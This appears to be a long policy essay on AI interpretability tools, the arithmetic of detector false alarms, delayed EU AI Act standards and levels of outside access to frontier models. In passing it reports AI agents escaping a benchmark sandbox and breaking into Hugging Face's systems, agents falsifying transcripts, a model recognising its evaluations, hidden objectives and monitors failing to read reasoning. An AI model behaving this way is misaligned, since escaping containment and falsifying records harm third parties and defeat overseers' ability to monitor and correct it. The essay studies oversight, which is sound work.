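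Written reasoning is becoming less useful for this purpose because more capable models can do more of their reasoning in their activations. When a model solves a problem without writing out the five steps a less capable model would need, a monitor can read only the answer. Besides Anthropic's finding about Claude Mythos 5.2, Lindsey cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

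Lindsey describes improving and evaluating activation monitors as urgent, so his team evidently does not regard them as finished. Compute also limits which tools are practical. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation, so explaining every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. It therefore suits close reading of a few passages, while monitoring every conversation requires a tool that uses much less compute, such as a probe.

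### The rise and partial fall of sparse autoencoders

Experts quickly changed their minds about an earlier tool, the sparse autoencoder. In 2023 Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract readable features from a small, one-layer model. In May 2024 it did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and some of the features were connected with deception, bias and security flaws in code. It seemed possible that auditors would soon have something like a dictionary of a model's concepts.

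Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Nanda said in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that for the first half of the year the team mostly tried to improve how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations, and learned little about whether the results were useful. The team then tried tasks with checkable answers. Sparse autoencoders did well at suggesting explanations nobody had expected. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simple probes and steering vectors did better.

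The team published its negative results in March 2025 and turned to "pragmatic" interpretability that December. It now starts from a safety problem, finds a measurable task that resembles the problem, and drops approaches that do not help with the task. Nanda, who leads the team, warns that researchers can easily fool themselves without such tests.

The results are evidence against using sparse autoencoders, which take a lot of compute to train, as detectors. They aren't evidence against using activations, because the probes and steering vectors that outperformed sparse autoencoders also need access to the model's internals. A regulator who had required sparse autoencoders in 2024 would have chosen the wrong tool for many purposes, but a requirement to provide access to activations would have allowed any of these methods.

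Sparse autoencoders also have a mixed record at finding hidden objectives. In March 2025 the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* described an exercise in which several teams investigated a model with a concealed goal. In a follow-up analysis of eight techniques, sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data ranked as the most effective. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that in later experiments, automated auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the flawed model's own data and failed with one trained on a corpus that lacked the invented documents. The earlier tool may have worked partly as an elaborate search for incriminating documents. Sparse autoencoders trained on general data did not reliably help in the 2026 benchmark either.

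### Two studies of one mechanism

Researchers can keep disagreeing even when they study the same simple mechanism. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks had learned to do abstract algebra, such as working out the result of reshuffling five objects twice in a row. One concluded that the networks represented the reshufflings as matrices and in effect multiplied them. The other concluded that the networks sorted the reshufflings into families and worked with those. In 2025, a third study showed that both explanations were partly correct, but that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare.

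This is how science normally corrects itself, but this correction took two years and concerned tiny networks that each performed a single task. An auditor may have a few weeks to examine a model that can write software and discuss medicine. If two auditors disagreed, a regulator could not wait for a third study.

Lan and colleagues list several ways competent researchers can go wrong. In activation patching, the choice of the second prompt can change which components appear to matter. A sparse autoencoder feature labelled with a concept may not respond to some instances of it, and steering can work less well on unfamiliar inputs.

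Some results are less doubtful than others. Researchers can test whether suppressing a direction in a model's activations reduces deceptive answers by measuring the answers before and after. That experiment can succeed even if researchers disagree about the algorithm behind the behaviour, just as doctors can establish that a drug lowers blood pressure before anyone knows exactly how.

### The dispute over whether neurons are already readable

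Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed that single neurons were too mixed to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief rested largely on misread evidence, some of which he had helped produce.

The most famous mixed neuron, in the early image-recognition model InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now argues that it responded to a V shape they share. He and his colleagues could originally interpret almost no neurons in the model's last layer. He retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

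For language models, his evidence includes preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a "pole". By his estimate, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The two sets of figures come from different models and methods, so the difference between them is not a direct measure of progress.

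Cammarata attributes many neurons' apparent mix of functions to growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw the neuron only after training might think its functions were unrelated. But Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations a researcher counts and on what qualifies as a single function.

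Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, reached a compatible result in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them respond. One neuron responds to both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, an unrelated password-cracking program, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

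Critics doubt that this amounts to understanding a model. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises some of their responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as difficult as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that the field understands less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field's progress.

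Both Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could be right, because they refer to different things. A researcher could label most of a model's neurons without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce a decision. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

The number of neurons involved also grows with model size. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper to the essay, argues that neurons are sparse and predictable. In its test of one model, keeping only about 8% of the neurons in selected components raised prediction error by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), allowed the same rise in error and tested 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share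 of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token as the smallest, so a complete explanation of its next word would be far longer.

Nanda's talk, given ten months before the essay, suggests a different objection. He said that insights can be true without being useful, and that near-complete reverse engineering had contributed nothing to one of the field's most valuable safety results. By his standard, readable neurons have to help with a practical task. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report some early successes in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer models worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also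 helped auditors find hidden behaviours.

If Cammarata is right, auditors would have a common starting point. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model may produce different lists of features, but neurons are part of the model itself, so two auditors would examine the same ones. They would still have to agree on what each neuron does. The evidence comes from open models, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders do not know whether it applies to the leading companies' unpublished designs.

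Goodfire has a commercial interest in whether interpretability tools are considered reliable enough to support decisions. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Results from researchers outside Goodfire, such as Shone and Dunlap, therefore deserve extra weight.

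### How false alarms accumulate

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose that a company handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and that a probe catches 95% of harmful conversations with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These are the same rates that Seth and Sankarapu cite for probes that detect deception. The probe flags 95 of the 100 harmful conversations, along with 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. The share of flags that are right is

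95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

For half of the flags to be right, the probe could make no more than about one false alarm in every 10,500 harmless conversations. To establish a rate that low, a company would need to test the probe on a very large number of harmless conversations, because a few hundred would be too few to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

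Whether it is acceptable that only 0.9% of flagged conversations are harmful depends on how the company uses the flags. A reviewer would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen conversations to find a harmful one, but only about 106 flagged by the probe. But if the company closed the account behind every flagged conversation, it would punish about 105 innocent customers for each guilty one.

A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. One that also caught 95% of harmful conversations and had a false-alarm rate of 1% would leave about 90 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones, so nearly half the remaining flags would be right. This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two probes that read the same layer might both wrongly flag a crime novel, so the second check should preferably use a different kind of evidence. A company could run a probe, which takes little compute,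 on every conversation and reserve human reviewers or a natural language autoencoder for the ones it flags.

The same arithmetic applies to a classifier that reads only text. It is a reason to be careful with any detector of rare events, including the black-box monitors that companies already use.

### How behavioural tests compare

Behavioural tests also have serious failures. Nanda describes how Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had learned to recognise when it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. Subtracting the difference seemed to stop the model from treating the evaluations as tests, which made them informative again. Nanda contrasts this safety result, which required white-box access and almost no theory, with reverse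 engineering.

Tests of dangerous knowledge can mislead in a similar way. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" to make a model forget hazardous information, then check the result with a quiz. Shone and Dunlap tested unlearning methods on cybersecurity knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A company could therefore wrongly conclude from a low quiz score that the knowledge was gone.

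The 2025 auditing exercise supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. The team with only ordinary access to the model failed to find its hidden goal. But since searching the training data was one of the most effective techniques, it is unclear how much of the difference came from seeing the model's internals. The follow-up analysis also found promising black-box methods, such as having the model answer as a different character.

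Reading what a model writes is cheaper and simpler than using interpretability tools, and sometimes it would apparently be enough. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post about the investigation, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its monitor of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

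The investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These falsifications were small in scale, but METR could not rule out better attempts that it had missed. Evidence from activations might have helped the investigators check the transcripts. According to Henry, neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations or interpretability, and METR could not run the main model involved.

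Better access alone might not have solved the problem. In their December 2025 statement, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over many steps in complicated settings. The incident fits that description. Interpretability has done best on shorter, narrower questions, particularly where researchers already had reason to distrust the behavioural result.

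### Leads, release decisions and legal findings

An investigator can use today's tools even if they are often wrong. In the case of the unexpected Russian answers, a correct explanation led the team to a fault they could see and repair. If the explanation had been misleading, they would have lost some time searching the training data. Similarly, a 12 to 15% success rate on the auditing benchmark is useful if someone can check each proposed cause with reasonable effort.

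A release decision is harder because the company also needs to know what to conclude when an audit finds nothing. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and its audit would find such an objective 15% of the time. Even if the audit never raises a false alarm, finding nothing should lower the company's estimate only to about 9%. Repeating the audit would help if each attempt had an independent chance of success, but a tool trained on the wrong layer might fail every time.

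In a post quoted by Henry (2026) in *Whatever the Odds*, Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but writes that "failure to do so tells us little." A company can therefore treat a well-confirmed finding of misalignment as a reason to delay a release, while treating a failure to find any as only a very weak reason to go ahead.

The tools can also influence a release decision by showing which behavioural tests to trust less. If a model seems to recognise that it is being tested much more often in one evaluation than in another, its good behaviour in the first is weaker evidence of how it will act in use. The company can rewrite that test or give more weight to the other. This only requires comparing tests, which is the use Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider their measurements fit for. They plan to include such checks in Anthropic's future pre-release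 audits.

Legal findings require more reliable evidence. When US federal courts decide whether to admit expert evidence, they consider whether the method has been tested, what its known error rate is and whether other experts accept it. Evidence from a natural language autoencoder would be hard to defend on all three. The tool can produce a different explanation each time it reads the same activation, a substantial share of its statements are false, and nobody has measured how often it is wrong about a model's reasoning. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when asked for odd ones because its instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers. The researchers could not reproduce this behaviour through Anthropic's public service, so an opposing expert without internal access could not have done so either.

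In the case of the rigged arithmetic tool, some of the explanations referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A lawyer suing the company could present the same text as proof of intent, and there is no accepted test for deciding which interpretation is correct.

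Evidence from inside a model can still help a legal case by leading investigators to something easier to prove. If the Russian answers had harmed a customer, the company could have given the court the faulty training examples, so the court would not have needed to rely on a machine-written account of the model's activations.

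## Why institutions take up technical controls slowly

Even a detector with a low, known error rate can't become part of the rules until people agree on how to use it and write that down. In the EU, a harmonised standard strengthens a company's legal position more than any other document, but takes years to develop.

### How a European standard is made

Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, describe six steps:

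1. The European Commission sends the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC a request that names the legal requirements to cover and a delivery date. The bodies can refuse, but they usually accept even if they doubt that they can meet the date.
2. A working group drafts the text. National standards bodies nominate the experts, whom CEN and CENELEC do not pay and who may not reveal what the drafts contain.
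3. The national bodies collect comments on the complete draft and vote on it, a step called the enquiry.
4. The working group revises the draft, and the national bodies hold a formal vote. A "no" can lead to another round of drafting.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission checks the standard against its request and the AI Act, then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Only then can a company that follows the standard rely on the presumption that it complies with the law.

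Drafters need unanimity or, failing that, consensus, and the enquiry often produces contradictory comments. For example, if a draft allows a false-alarm rate of up to 0.1% for a probe that detects personal data, one country might object that this is too lax for hospitals, and another that small companies could never afford to test for it. The working group can look for a compromise, reject one of the comments and risk a "no" in the formal vote, or leave the threshold out. Leaving it out is quicker, but the standard may then fail the Commission's check because it no longer covers what the Commission asked for.

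Thresholds are particularly hard to set for AI. Pouget and colleagues explain that food safety experts can set a limit on the lead in a sample because they have long experience and laboratory tests to draw on. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the experts working on the AI Act can do the same for such a varied field, and expect the standards to rely on processes that need expert judgement. Such a standard would require a company to validate its probe, but probably wouldn't set a minimum accuracy.

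In the United States, according to O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, safety experts in industry usually first agree informally on good practices. Private bodies then turn some of these into standards, which legislators or regulators may refer to in binding rules. The EU starts with the law and fills in the details afterwards. Either way, the drafters need a practice that most experts accept, and interpretability researchers still disagree about how to validate some of their main methods.

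### Fifty interviews about standards for advanced AI

The fullest study of these difficulties is Roberts and Ziosi (2025). It examines fairness in large language models, a complicated subject on which policy is already fairly mature. The 50 interviewees included standards writers, employees of competing organisations, and people in government and business who decide whether to adopt the standards. Roberts and Ziosi wanted this mixture because standards writers have an interest in seeing more standards. They had little choice but to ask insiders, since no public dataset records which companies follow which standards. The study therefore shows how experienced people explain the delays, but does not measure how much each cause contributes.

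The interviewees thought well of the standards bodies' reputation and procedures, but described four obstacles.

Companies have weak incentives to adopt the standards. A railway company needs the standard gauge so that its trains can run on its neighbours' tracks, but a fairness standard mainly benefits people outside the company, so someone else has to give the company a reason to follow it. In some industries, a few large buyers can require suppliers to get certified, but AI companies' customers are spread across the economy and few have that power. Interviewees also felt overwhelmed by the number of similar documents from industry groups and government institutes.

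Another obstacle is that fairness depends on values, while standards bodies expect participants to argue on technical grounds. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the United States, a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of the most favoured group's is a possible sign of discrimination. If an employer interviews half the men who apply and 35% of the women, the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold. One interviewee said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom, whose equality law is different.

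Participation is also unequal. The main international committee on AI has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, but civil society groups, small companies and poorer countries have less influence than one might expect from these numbers. One interviewee contrasted well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society representatives who struggle to find five hours. Some large companies place experts on several national committees, which helps them because each country has one vote. Yet several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, are largely absent.

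The last obstacle is speed. An ISO standard usually takes 18 to 36 months. A faster procedure lets an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval, but it involves less scrutiny and is still slow compared with AI development. Efforts to widen participation have slowed the process further, because newcomers sometimes reopened points that the others had almost settled. One interviewee estimated that becoming comfortable with the process takes more than 18 months, which is longer than the shortest ISO projects take.

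Roberts and Ziosi considered three ways forward. Newer organisations could replace the traditional standards bodies, as happened with the internet, when engineers supported the Internet Engineering Task Force and ISO's standards had little success. But unlike internet companies, AI companies don't need common standards to make their products work together. The traditional bodies could instead work faster, though this would risk losing the careful consensus that gives their work its authority. Roberts and Ziosi prefer the third option, in which the standards bodies handle well-established "trailing-edge" matters and faster partners handle "leading-edge" tests. They note that government AI institutes could be such partners, but that the institutes' links with the standards bodies still appear weak.

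Roberts and Ziosi did not intend their case to represent every subject, so applying it to interpretability is an inference. The obstacles of speed and weak incentives probably apply almost unchanged. Values matter less for the tools themselves, because whether activation patching changes an answer is a factual question, but people would still have to decide how many missed deceptions they can tolerate. Participation may be a worse problem, because a few companies have much of the expertise and at least one of them rarely attends.

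A commenter on O'Keefe and colleagues' article, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, adds that standards spread good practice from the leading companies to everyone else, but that it is hard to influence the leaders with them. On that view, an interpretability standard would improve practice more at a company that adapts someone else's model than at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

### The European standards and their missed deadlines

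The EU's AI Act shows how long writing technical standards can take, even when a law calls for them. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee that June, before they had a formal request. The Commission issued the request on 22 May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the request covers ten subjects, including risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The final text of the Act did not appear until July 2024, so the drafters worked without it for the first 14 months.

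CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, missed the April 2025 deadline for drafting technical standards to support the AI Act. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

On 30 September 2025 the two bodies' technical boards took the unusual step of no longer registering proposals for new AI standards that had no direct link to the Commission's request. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication, reports that the pause was to last until the enquiries on the requested standards were complete. A proposal that autumn for a separate European standard on interpretability would have had to wait.

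Two weeks later, the boards tried to speed up the existing work. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

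CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's briefing, reports that several committee members objected to the plan, warning that it could damage consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The plan gave the drafting to fewer people on subjects such as bias and datasets, where agreement had been hardest to reach. A company that followed the first version might also have to change its procedures when the postponed comments led to a second version.

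Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the EU's ombudsman about how open and inclusive the development of EU standards for AI was. On 27 November 2026 the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Meeting that request could well take more time.

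In late 2025, revisions were taking up the drafters' time. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the group working on risk management was going through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its text. Drafters were also rewriting the cybersecurity draft because the Commission had found that it fell short of what a harmonised standard needs. The committee expected to send a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight to enquiry in January 2026. A later list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, shows three separate drafts on these subjects, all still in development.

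### The postponement of the high-risk rules

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the law's timetable. Under its Digital Omnibus on AI, the rules for high-risk systems would start to apply 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other help were available, and by set final dates at the latest. Industry groups mostly welcomed a delay, though some preferred fixed dates. Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about the delay and thought the package went far beyond "targeted modification".

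Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026 and chose fixed dates. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

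| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The law gives two main reasons for the delay: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026) adds that the EU was under considerable geopolitical pressure to regulate technology companies less, so the late standards were one of several causes. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) criticises the Omnibus for only buying Brussels time, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

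CEN and CENELEC have completed one of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It took effect almost 41 months after the request. About 29 of those months passed before the enquiry began, so most of the time went to drafting rather than voting.

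The other standards were still in development on 21 October. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, written before the Omnibus passed, reports that several were expected only by April 2027. That would be two years after the first deadline and about seven months before the rules apply to stand-alone systems. The Commission plans to issue non-binding guidelines if the standards are still missing. The AI Act also lets it write binding "common specifications" when standards bodies don't produce the standards, so some of the wait is a political choice.

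EN 18286 also casts some doubt on Roberts and Ziosi's proposal to limit standards bodies to established matters. The limit would stop them from standardising immature science, but it may not make them quick. EN 18286 covers quality management, which is about as settled a subject as AI governance offers. ISO/IEC 42001 already covered AI management, but the Commission decided that its goals and definitions did not match the Act. Fitting familiar procedures to the new law still took more than three years.

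The requested standards cover high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models that interpretability researchers mostly worry about. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any standards on those models. It points companies to its Code of Practice instead, although following the Code does not create the same legal presumption as following a standard. Nobody has given the standards bodies a deadline for a standard on testing frontier models, so that standard isn't late in the way the others are.

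### If a committee had standardised sparse autoencoders

In May 2024, when Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, sparse autoencoders looked like the obvious candidate for a standard on reading a model's internals. The table shows when a standard would have appeared if work had begun that month or at either of two later points. The last column assumes the same 41 months that EN 18286 took from request to legal effect.

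| Start | After 18 months | After 36 months | After 41 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, features from Claude 3 Sonnet | November 2025 | May 2027 | October 2027 |
| May 2026, natural language autoencoders | November 2027 | May 2029 | October 2029 |
| December 2026 | June 2028 | December 2029 | May 2030 |

Google DeepMind's team set sparse autoencoders aside in March 2025, after simpler methods did better at detecting known concepts. A hypothetical standard begun in May 2024 would still have been in development, since its earliest publication date would have been November 2025 and the later ISO date May 2027.

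A slow process delays good methods as well as bad ones. In this case, it kept auditors from training on a standard tool that soon lost favour, but it didn't lead to the discovery that probes worked better. Researchers discovered that by running comparisons, which they would have done whether or not a committee was meeting.

DeepMind published its negative results on sparse autoencoders when an 18-month standards project would have been little more than half finished, so the committee might have noticed them in time to change course. But sparse autoencoders still had some uses, so the experts would probably have been divided. Perhaps the most likely outcome would have been a stalled or much weaker draft, though an obsolete standard was also possible.

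How much the delay matters also depends on what the committee was writing. Rules for reporting any internal detector's error rate on examples its makers had not seen would have applied equally to probes and sparse autoencoders, so delaying them would have been a loss. The missing European standards mostly resemble such rules. Few people expect a scientific discovery to change what a company should log, so delaying these standards is harder to defend as caution.

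### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars call the law's lag behind technology the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert made it the subject of a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant saw two causes: laws often assume that technology will stay as it is, and legislatures, regulators and courts were becoming slower to revise them. The AI Act fits this description fairly well. Legislators tried to avoid the first cause by leaving technical details to standards, but the standards were slow too.

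Faster rules might not be better, although the pacing problem suggests they would be. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem he described is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem.

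Sparse autoencoders illustrate the early half of the dilemma, since a committee in 2024 could not have known which tool to choose. The later half applies more to the models than to the tools. Sengupta and colleagues want developers to build audit hooks into a model from the start. If regulators wait until everyone trusts the tools that would use those hooks, they will find it easier to choose a tool, but companies will already have built products on models without the hooks, and those models will be more expensive to change.

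Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct once they learn more. A requirement that companies keep a sample of activations from each safety evaluation would be easy to drop if it proved useless. A rule that made a model's release depend on one probe would be harder to undo, because companies might have trained their models to satisfy that probe.

### Automatic train braking in the United States

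American railways were slow to adopt positive train control, even though people agreed on what it was supposed to do. The system stops a train automatically if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, first recommended such a system in 1970, after two commuter trains collided head-on in Connecticut in 1969. Congress made the technology compulsory on many lines in October 2008, a month after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people. It gave the railways until the end of 2015, then extended the deadline, and they finished in December 2020.

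The law came 38 years after the first recommendation, and full operation took another 12. The 38 years overstate the institutional delay, because the early systems were crude and expensive. The 12 years are a better measure, since the law was in place and the railways knew what they had to install. They still needed five years more than Congress had originally allowed, because they had to fit equipment to thousands of locomotives, obtain radio frequencies and make different companies' systems work together. The federal regulator had also estimated that the costs would far exceed the safety benefits, which helps explain why it did not act until Congress ordered it to.

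Companies can add a probe to a model much faster than railways can equip a locomotive, so the 12 years do not predict how long interpretability tools will take to adopt. One slow case also cannot show what is typical, but it is some evidence against expecting institutions to adopt a tool fairly soon after it works. A fatal accident influenced the timing of the law more than any improvement in the equipment did.

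### Staff, cost, liability and commercial need

Consensus explains why a standard takes years once work has begun. Other causes affect whether anyone begins, and how many capable people join in.

There is good evidence that the drafting committees are short of expertise. Commission officials told the joint committee in November 2025 that the delays were largely linked to a lack of technical experts. About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for that meeting, so the shortage must be of people with the right knowledge and enough time. EU money helps only a little, because the amount per expert is small. The Commission's FAQ mentions a fellowship programme that has paid over €7 million to more than 900 standards experts, or roughly €8,000 each. An interpretability researcher at a leading company would give up far more than that by spending a year on a committee.

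The evidence is less direct for regulators. The Omnibus records that national authorities started work late, but does not attribute the delay to a lack of engineers. The two problems probably overlap, since an authority that has only just opened is unlikely to employ anyone who can evaluate an interpretability probe.

Cost influences legislators. The Commission estimated that postponing the high-risk rules would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, and it used such savings to justify the Omnibus. These figures cover compliance in general, so they do not show that interpretability is too expensive. Probes take little computing power, so cost is a poor explanation for their absence from the rules.

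Liability could either encourage companies to adopt technical controls or deter them. If a company follows a harmonised standard, the authorities have to prove that its product breaks the law, which gives companies a strong reason to want a standard. O'Keefe and colleagues add that American law gives genuine standard-setting special protection from antitrust claims, so competitors can work on safety together at less legal risk. But they also expect an established standard to become a minimum against which people judge every developer. A company that ran a probe and ignored its warnings would also create evidence against itself. That might well deter some companies, but it is the least documented of these causes.

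The lack of commercial need has better support as an explanation. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said OpenAI was absent from standards work because its models do not have to connect with a competitor's, so it can sell them without agreeing on a standard. Rakuten adopted its detector of personal data without any standard because the tool solved a problem the company already had. A legislator or regulator would probably have to ask for a standard for detectors of hidden objectives. The developers who know most about such detectors would also have to share their methods with competitors and let outsiders test them on real models, which many resist for reasons of secrecy and security.

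## Who is allowed to look inside frontier models

An outside body can use interpretability tools on a closed commercial model only if the developer lets it, because the tools all read or change the model's activations. A more accurate probe doesn't help an auditor who has only a chat window. Building a natural language autoencoder also requires a copy of the weights. Testers can practise on open-weight models, but they generally have to train a new probe for each model, so they still need access to the closed one.

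*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) sorts evaluation methods by the access they require. Black-box access is enough for red-teaming and for tests on unfamiliar kinds of data. Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors require the activations of particular layers, and tracing a circuit requires access to more of the model. The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights. This matters for policy because auditors need to use a model's internals but don't need their own copy.

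### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice promises evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what counts as appropriate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three access levels and matches each to one of the standards of practice that the Code defines.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Matching term in the Code |
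|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, chain of thought, versions from different stages of training, versions without safety training | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, token probabilities, control over sampling, responses of the safety filters | Adds the methods behind the company's tests and the settings of its tools | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
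| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, logits and fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator chooses | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

At AL1, an evaluator can find obvious dangers by asking questions. At AL2, the evaluator can also fine-tune the model to stop it refusing and see whether a dangerous ability returns. Only AL3 includes activations, which an outsider would need to run a probe or test whether a model represents its own statement as false. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

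They base the match with the Code partly on what companies have already done. Black-box access before release is common, so they call it best practice. Companies have at various times offered outsiders fine-tuning, token probabilities and control over sampling, so those count as the state of the art. As far as they knew, nobody had given outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model, so AL3 goes beyond the state of the art.

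Under this method, companies that withhold access to their models' activations help keep that access from counting as state of the art. The Code would support a stricter reading, since it defines the state of the art by the forefront of research and lists activations among the things evaluators may need. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and expect their levels to change.

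### What evaluators gain and what companies risk

The main benefit they claim for deeper access is fewer missed dangers. Token probabilities show how this can work. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who draws 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see the model's probability for each token can instead calculate

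*P*(answer) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

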